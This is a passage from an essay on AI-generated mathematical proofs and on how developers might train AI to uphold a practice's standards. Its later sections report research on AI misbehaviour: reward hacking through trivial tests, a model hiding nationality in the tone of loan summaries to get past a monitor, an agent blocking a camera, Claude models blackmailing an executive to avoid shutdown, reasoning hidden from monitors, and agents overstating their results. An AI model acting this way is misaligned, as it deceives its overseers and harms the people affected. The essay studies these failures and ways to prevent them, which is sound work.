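De Toffoli and Duede want both kinds of proof. Ideas without a complete proof can also slow a field down, because nobody knows whether it is safe to build on them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that a machine proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They regard OpenAI's October release as pollution, because such proofs take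 little effort to produce but a great deal of human attention to absorb.

One of their examples concerns definitions. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler gave a formula for solids with flat faces, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

$$V-E+F=2$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is $8-12+6=2$. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they settled which solids Euler's formula was about. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI could give a flawless proof about the wrong definition, and that nobody would have the debate needed to correct the definition.

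That danger is real for obscure problems but small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted its formal statement before Alpöge used it. DeMillo and Lipton also point to bugs that let invalid proofs through Lean and at least one independent checker. People ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, so a shared bug is very unlikely.

DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger point when they ask what use an unreadable proof is. But many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and even an unreadable proof of it lets mathematicians drop the "if". DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically goes through mathematics doing this, and that the interesting part of such a theorem never depended on the hypothesis. But someone deciding what to work on next would still want to know which of those theorems' conclusions hold for the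 actual primes.

De Toffoli and Duede also consider the comparison with chess and Go, where people kept playing after machines became unbeatable. MacIntyre's child can still get all the internal goods of chess, however strong the computers are. But they see no reason for mathematicians to retreat to doing mathematics for its own sake, because mathematics isn't a contest to be the best at answering questions. Even a clear proof from an AI would not finish mathematics, which also involves forming concepts, asking new questions, connecting distant fields and teaching.

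Much of the work in mathematics can happen before there is a problem to solve. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by the mathematician David Bessis, describes a theorem whose exact statement and proof were not hard to write down. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state, so nobody could have put the theorem on a list of open problems for an AI.

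### Eighteen pages a month later

On Grietzer's account, excellent mathematics builds on excellent earlier work and tends to lead to more excellent work. The October results clearly build on excellent earlier work. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative.

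Leech and colleagues, who include Grietzer, ask whether each major result enables further work. One of the October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Four other papers in the release cite it, and a follow-up appeared within days. Another paper, on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two more results from the release. AI mathematics can therefore build on itself, and Grietzer's conditions might hold for a body of work that hardly any human reads. Only the requirement that excellence usually goes with qualities like clear exposition would count against such work.

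The best evidence that people can build on machine results comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with $n$ variables, each either true or false. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that clever methods could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor, so that for some fixed $c>0$ every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is, apart from a much smaller factor,

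$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As $n$ grows, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed $c$, but it falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when $n$ is 65,536 and still one half when $n$ is $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. Hardly anyone will use this algorithm to solve puzzles faster, so most of its value must come from what people learn from it.

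Researchers began learning from the proof within days. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that gives a somewhat slower algorithm. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a consequence for how quickly an ordinary computer can imitate one that always guesses correctly. OpenAI arranged for three experts to verify and study the original proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

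A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They say the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. Knowing that the hypothesis was false probably helped too, since people rarely search hard for an algorithm they believe can't exist.

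This supports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that mathematicians would find new uses for the October results once they understood the ideas in them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also criticises a group of mathematicians who objected that nobody had asked for the work. He imagines G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy strange new formulas.

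But the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a favourable case, because it was famous and hundreds of experts already knew the area. Few of the other results will get the attention of O'Donnell, Impagliazzo and Paturi in the same month. A fairer test would take the fifty least famous of the 372 problems and check in five years how many of the proofs anyone had explained or used.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

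On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof, rewritten with Claude. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the new version proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, and had passed every check by the next day.

A longer proof can be easier to understand. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. A developer who rewarded an AI for short proofs would get the compact edition, although people trying to learn from the proof would do better with the longer one.

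The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has been trying to write an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November his guide had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it fully proves. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, which might help a person start to get a feel for the argument.

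Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last. Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years. It is therefore too early to say whether this proof will lead to as much good mathematics as Szemerédi's, which was also hard to follow at first.

### New rules for a conference

Researchers in theoretical computer science publish much of their best work at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most important. Its committee of 99 researchers voted to change the rules for 2027 after what STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes as intense debates. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared a flood of papers, many of them mediocre,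 and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their results.

Under the new rules, nobody may put their name on more than five submissions. Authors can no longer be anonymous, and their papers are public from the start. The STOC call for papers allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it, but requires all authors to be human and take responsibility for the work. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties.

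STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its authors can't explain it. In the past the committee could mostly assume that authors understood their own proofs, so it didn't need to test their understanding.

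The change also passes the test for drift that Laudan's work suggests. It responds to the discovery that people can now produce good proofs without understanding them. The old rules depended on people understanding the good proofs they produced. People who will have to follow the new rules debated and voted on them, and they call the rules experiments.

The rules may still not work well. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual 800 and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. A video is also only a proxy for understanding, since someone could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but the committee couldn't hold one for each submission.

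FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is still deciding what to do. In a survey open until January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are asking researchers which of the conference's traditional purposes should remain priorities. Hexagon, a new online archive, labels papers by how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the content humans understand. Its label for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, reads "Human understanding: some parts".

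### Excellent results and taking part

The events of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can produce excellent mathematical results, by mathematicians' standards as well as a proof checker's. They also suggest that it can do so without caring about mathematics in the way Grietzer recommends. If these models learned largely from automatic checks of the kind the *Leiden Declaration* describes, a fixed and narrow measure of success was enough to make them very capable. Lehman and Stanley's warning about ambitious objectives also needs qualifying. OpenAI gave its model thousands of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and it solved several hundred, though Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that it missed more than 90% of them.

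So developers don't need to align an AI to the practice of mathematics to get great theorems from it. The case for doing so has to rest on other things, such as how the AI treats people and how it affects the field.

Whether the AI takes part in mathematics is a separate question, and Cohn's description of open problems suggests a way to judge it. People who take up someone else's problem try to help others understand the solution, and pose new problems when they can. This standard doesn't exclude the problem-solvers Gowers defends, because they also give talks, answer questions and supervise students. In October, OpenAI's model received 372 problems and produced manuscripts, but people did most of the explaining. In that respect the model was more like MacIntyre's bricklayer, who builds to someone else's plan.

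OpenAI is at least as responsible for this as the model, because it chose the problems and decided to publish hundreds of answers at once. According to Leech and colleagues, it released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so readers mostly can't see which approaches failed. Mathematicians learn a lot from failed approaches, as Gowers did from the cubes. A model that had spent the same effort on ten problems and then answered experts' questions about them for a month might have looked much more like a colleague.

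Some uses of AI in 2026 came closer to that. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT to test definitions and sketches while developing their own proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Finding gaps in a colleague's argument is as much a part of mathematics as proving theorems, though in this case people chose the draft, asked the models about it and decided which objections to send to Vakil.

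## Can an AI be trained to take part in a practice?

Developers can train an AI to prove theorems by rewarding it for proofs that a computer accepts. To train it to take part in mathematics as a practice, they would also have to reward qualities that proof checkers don't measure, such as clear explanations and a good choice of problems. Grietzer sketches a way to do this in an appendix to the essay in The Gradient.

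In the sketch, a judge, most likely a language model, rates each action for some quality $x$, such as mathematical excellence or honesty. Training then makes highly rated actions more likely. The total reward levels off as the ratings add up, so the AI can't keep gaining by doing more good work in the future, much as in Grietzer's two-part decision rule. The sketch depends on four testable conditions.

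### What would have to be true

The rating has to pick out something a model can generalise from. Suppose developers reward a medical AI for good judgement in cardiology, surgery and emergency care. If "good medicine" is a single quality that the AI can learn, the AI should also get better at treating children without training on them. If it improves only on cases like the ones it has seen, it has learned separate habits, and the rating doesn't meet this condition.

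Good work also has to give an AI the means to do more good work, or at least nearly make up for the power the AI gives up by doing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI doing research has twelve months. If it starts on good research at once, and each month's work attracts collaborators who raise its output by 5%, it does 15.9 months' worth of work at its starting rate. If it first spends three months acquiring computers that raise its output by 40%, and then grows at the same 5%, it does only 15.4. But if the computers double its output, it does 22.1, well above what it would do by starting research at once. Researchers could compare the two plans in a simulated scientific community before trusting an AI with a real budget.

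Skill and quality must also be able to rise together. Grietzer grants that the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a nice manager can still improve by mastering techniques that are both nice and effective. Since training changes a model in small steps, there must always be a next step that adds skill without reducing niceness. An AI that sold insurance would fail this condition if it reached a point where every further gain in sales came from misleading customers.

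Even if such a path exists, training may not follow it. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* calls reinforcement learning "almost inherently corrosive to virtue", because it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. This seems too strong, since developers can reward an AI for resisting temptation, but the worry is fair when training rewards sales and ignores how the AI made them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for estimating how much each pressure in training makes a trait more or less common. Developers could use something like it to see whether an AI was becoming less honest while its sales were still rising.

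The fourth condition is that developers can use each trained model to build a better judge, and can then repeat the process. Grietzer leaves human experts to decide whether the new judge captures the quality better. In mathematics, developers could check this by collecting papers on which the old and new judges disagree and asking mathematicians for their verdicts, without telling them which judge gave which verdict. If the mathematicians mostly agreed with the old judge, the process would have gone wrong. A more capable model isn't always a better judge. In the AI version of Picbreeder, for example, Gemini 3 Pro produced a less varied collection than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

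Nobody has run Grietzer's whole procedure, but developers already use or study methods that resemble parts of it.

### Marking the working

A language model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through two mistakes that cancel out. If developers reward only the final answer, they reinforce the mistakes as well. The alternative is to reward each step, much as a teacher gives marks for working:

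1. A model writes out its solutions in steps.
2. People mark each step as right or wrong.
3. A second model learns to predict those marks.
4. Developers use its predictions to train the first model, or to pick the best of several attempts.

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using school mathematics problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers, but with feedback on steps, far fewer of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and about 800,000 marks on steps. A judge trained on those marks picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a judge trained on final answers.

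This was an advance on rewarding answers alone, and it brought training closer to how people learn a practice. But almost everyone agrees on whether a step in school algebra is correct, while a step in research can be correct and still lead nowhere. Someone has to judge whether the research step is worth taking.

### Rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that relies on exactly that judgement. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI does something early on that makes a high score easier to get later.

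In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that raise the sum of present and future rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, it maximises

$$r_t+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_j\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum over later steps. It replaces it with the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

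$$r^{I}_t+r^{A}_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. The AI can still act with the future in mind, but it learns to do so from what the overseer expects to work, not from later rewards.

In one experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point, but the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 2 and 1.7, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are both 1, so it doesn't favour easy tests, and even slight approval for coverage from an overseer will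 push the model towards thorough ones.

Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so almost any program could pass them. This model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback and earned lower rewards, but it wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through the tone of the rewritten application. It wrote approvingly of the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher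 who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty may not have taught the first model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone instead. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before the training began.

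In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, and the task ended if a camera saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. It still did this when the researchers made the overseer's foresight somewhat less accurate, but when that foresight was very poor, the agent had to plan a few steps ahead itself to finish the task.

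These tests are small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and for the programming task the researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The researchers also don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it lowers performance and the harms it prevents are still limited. But the experiments isolate an important risk for practices. A model can learn to undermine its own assessment even when the feedback on each step is reasonable, because it also learns from how the whole task turns out.

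MONA is the closest thing so far to training an apprentice. A master carpenter can tell an apprentice that a joint will hold before anyone builds the table. In Grietzer's theory, good work tends to lead to more good work, and in MONA the overseer's approval is an estimate of whether a particular step will. MONA would also deal with the imagined AI that won Dr Amin over to short, confident verdicts, since that plan worked only in the second month.

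MONA does not stop an AI from misleading its overseer within a single step. An AI can flatter its user in one reply, or write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues would combine MONA with other methods to catch such tricks, which they expect to be easier to detect than multi-step plans.

The more basic limit is that the AI learns only strategies that make sense to an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance. Painters of icons might not have approved of Rembrandt's portraits either, so a method that protects a practice's present standards could also keep an AI from extending them.

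### Teaching character in writing

Approval of single steps gives little information about why one step is better than another. The leading developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use these documents in training.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the company's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

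OpenAI has said that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command instead, which is closer to the role of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant than to pursuing a terminal objective. If a user seems about to do something they will regret, the model may raise the point, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

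In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character and virtue than OpenAI's Spec does. He regrets that the new Spec plays down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which OpenAI counted as matters of style. In a practice, curiosity is more than a matter of style, because a mathematician, for example, would have trouble finding anything worth proving without it. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

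Both documents mainly describe ways of acting that apply to any activity, which Grietzer calls adverbial practices. Neither could teach a model what makes a proof illuminating. Still, if developers can teach honesty by explaining it, they may be able to teach the standards of a practice in a similar way.

### Does the lesson carry over?

Anthropic has tested how far such teaching generalises. In earlier experiments, its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed an executive after learning from company emails that he was having an affair and was about to shut them down.

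*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model acted on its own, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave, including science fiction. It also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

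| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI's ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice is the most interesting case, because the people in it face the temptation and the AI only helps them think. To produce it, Claude wrote a difficult question based on a section of the constitution, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without the rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. So the improvement came mostly from the quality of the reasoning in the answers rather than from their subject.

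In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks designed to teach harmlessness. A long round of training for skill would be a harder test.

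Training directly for the test was much less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

These results support Grietzer's first condition in the case of honesty and restraint. A model that learns why an action is good seems to learn something broader than a model that only copies the action, as MacIntyre would expect of an apprentice. The results are weaker evidence about excellence in a field. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in tasks that encourage hacking. An AI would have to learn to care about good programming or research while doing programming or research tasks, but a badly designed reward in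 those same tasks can teach it to cheat.

Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

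The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and they worked with older models on a few kinds of dilemma, whereas Lindsey had the later record of more capable models in real use. Anyone planning to train an AI for medicine could sensibly conclude that good reasons help, but that good behaviour in one area is only modest evidence of good behaviour in another.

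The reasons a model acts on are also becoming harder to check. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge who wants to reward an AI for doing the right thing for the right reason may therefore have less and less evidence of its reasons.

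### Research without an answer key

What a model has learned about good work should show most clearly when it has no automatic check on its progress. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving AI agents two research questions on which human researchers had not yet published their work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions make a very small sample, and the researchers had their own ideas about how to answer them. Even so, the agents fell short on the part of the work that a benchmark would not have measured.

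In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

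The models' reports also overstated their results, which matters more for a practice than the low scores do. Many good researchers fail to invent a new method in a given month. But a field can't learn from failures reported as successes, and MacIntyre thought nobody could achieve the internal goods of a practice without being honest about their shortcomings.

AI does much better at research when it has a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in another model. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and used benchmark scores to decide what to try next. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up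 to eight hours. The improvements also showed up on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in models more than four times as large. Starting the agents with ideas from the human researchers didn't help.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, which reduced the risk of missing a mistake through flawed human judgement. Anthropic cautions that the behavioural tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in the world, and that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

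The constructions AI found in mathematics the same autumn suggest that it can have original ideas. The contrast more likely arose because the models had plenty of training on tasks with clear scores and much less on deciding what a good result would be. If so, a better judge of open-ended work might improve them quickly, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to build one.

### Gaming the judge

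A learned judge of excellence is itself a proxy. It predicts what experts would say about a piece of work, and an AI trained to maximize its ratings will learn whatever raises them.

Suppose a judge of mathematical writing is almost always right, but one paper in 10,000 has a style that earns it 10 out of 10 when it deserves a 2. An editor who uses the judge to compare 20 papers has about a 0.2% chance of seeing such a paper. An AI that writes a million papers during training will produce about a hundred of them, and the training will reinforce whatever they have in common, so the style will soon stop being rare. The judge would still look excellent in tests on papers written by people.

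Adding more qualities to the rating doesn't remove the difficulty, since the judge can be wrong about each one. Asking the judge to value honesty doesn't remove it either, because the AI then learns to seem honest to the judge.

The best reply is that experts should keep revising the judge. People in a practice regularly do this with one another. When students discover that examiners like a certain kind of essay, good examiners notice and stop rewarding it. Mathematicians could likewise read the AI's papers, find the ones the judge overrates, and train a new judge that marks them down. This is why Grietzer's fourth condition is so important. The AI doesn't need a perfect judge if experts replace each judge once they find its mistakes, but a fixed benchmark, like the one that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, isn't corrected in this way.

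The reply is good, but it relies on experts to spot the mistakes, and some mistakes are nearly invisible. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models that learn by imitating a "teacher" model's answers. Removing the answers that showed an unwanted trait often failed to keep the trait out of the student. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of questions removed a tendency to blackmail, but deleting those questions did not. If one generation of AI helps train the judge of the next, it could pass on habits that no mathematician would find by reading the examples.

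Each time developers correct the judge with a set of expert opinions, they also lose that set as an independent check, just as Anthropic could learn little about Claude Sonnet 4.5 from dilemmas resembling those the model had trained on. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new expert opinions and hold some out of training. In medicine, that means paying good doctors to assess the AI's work when they could be seeing patients.

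Another problem is that Grietzer's proposal conflicts with MONA. Grietzer suggests using data from earlier training runs to improve the judge, but Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking returned when approval depended on results. In the loan experiment, they based approval on what a fixed copy of the model then decided, and the AI learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. Revising a judge between runs should be safer, because it is slower and leaves people time to look for such tricks. But it still lets the consequences of the AI's work shape its later rewards, yet a judge of medicine that never learned from patients' outcomes would be useless.

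Developers could reduce the danger by letting the judge learn only from results that people have examined and can explain. The AI's standards would then improve about as fast as its human colleagues could follow its work. Mathematicians may need years to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a company would find it hard to wait for them if a rival was willing to reward results that nobody understood.
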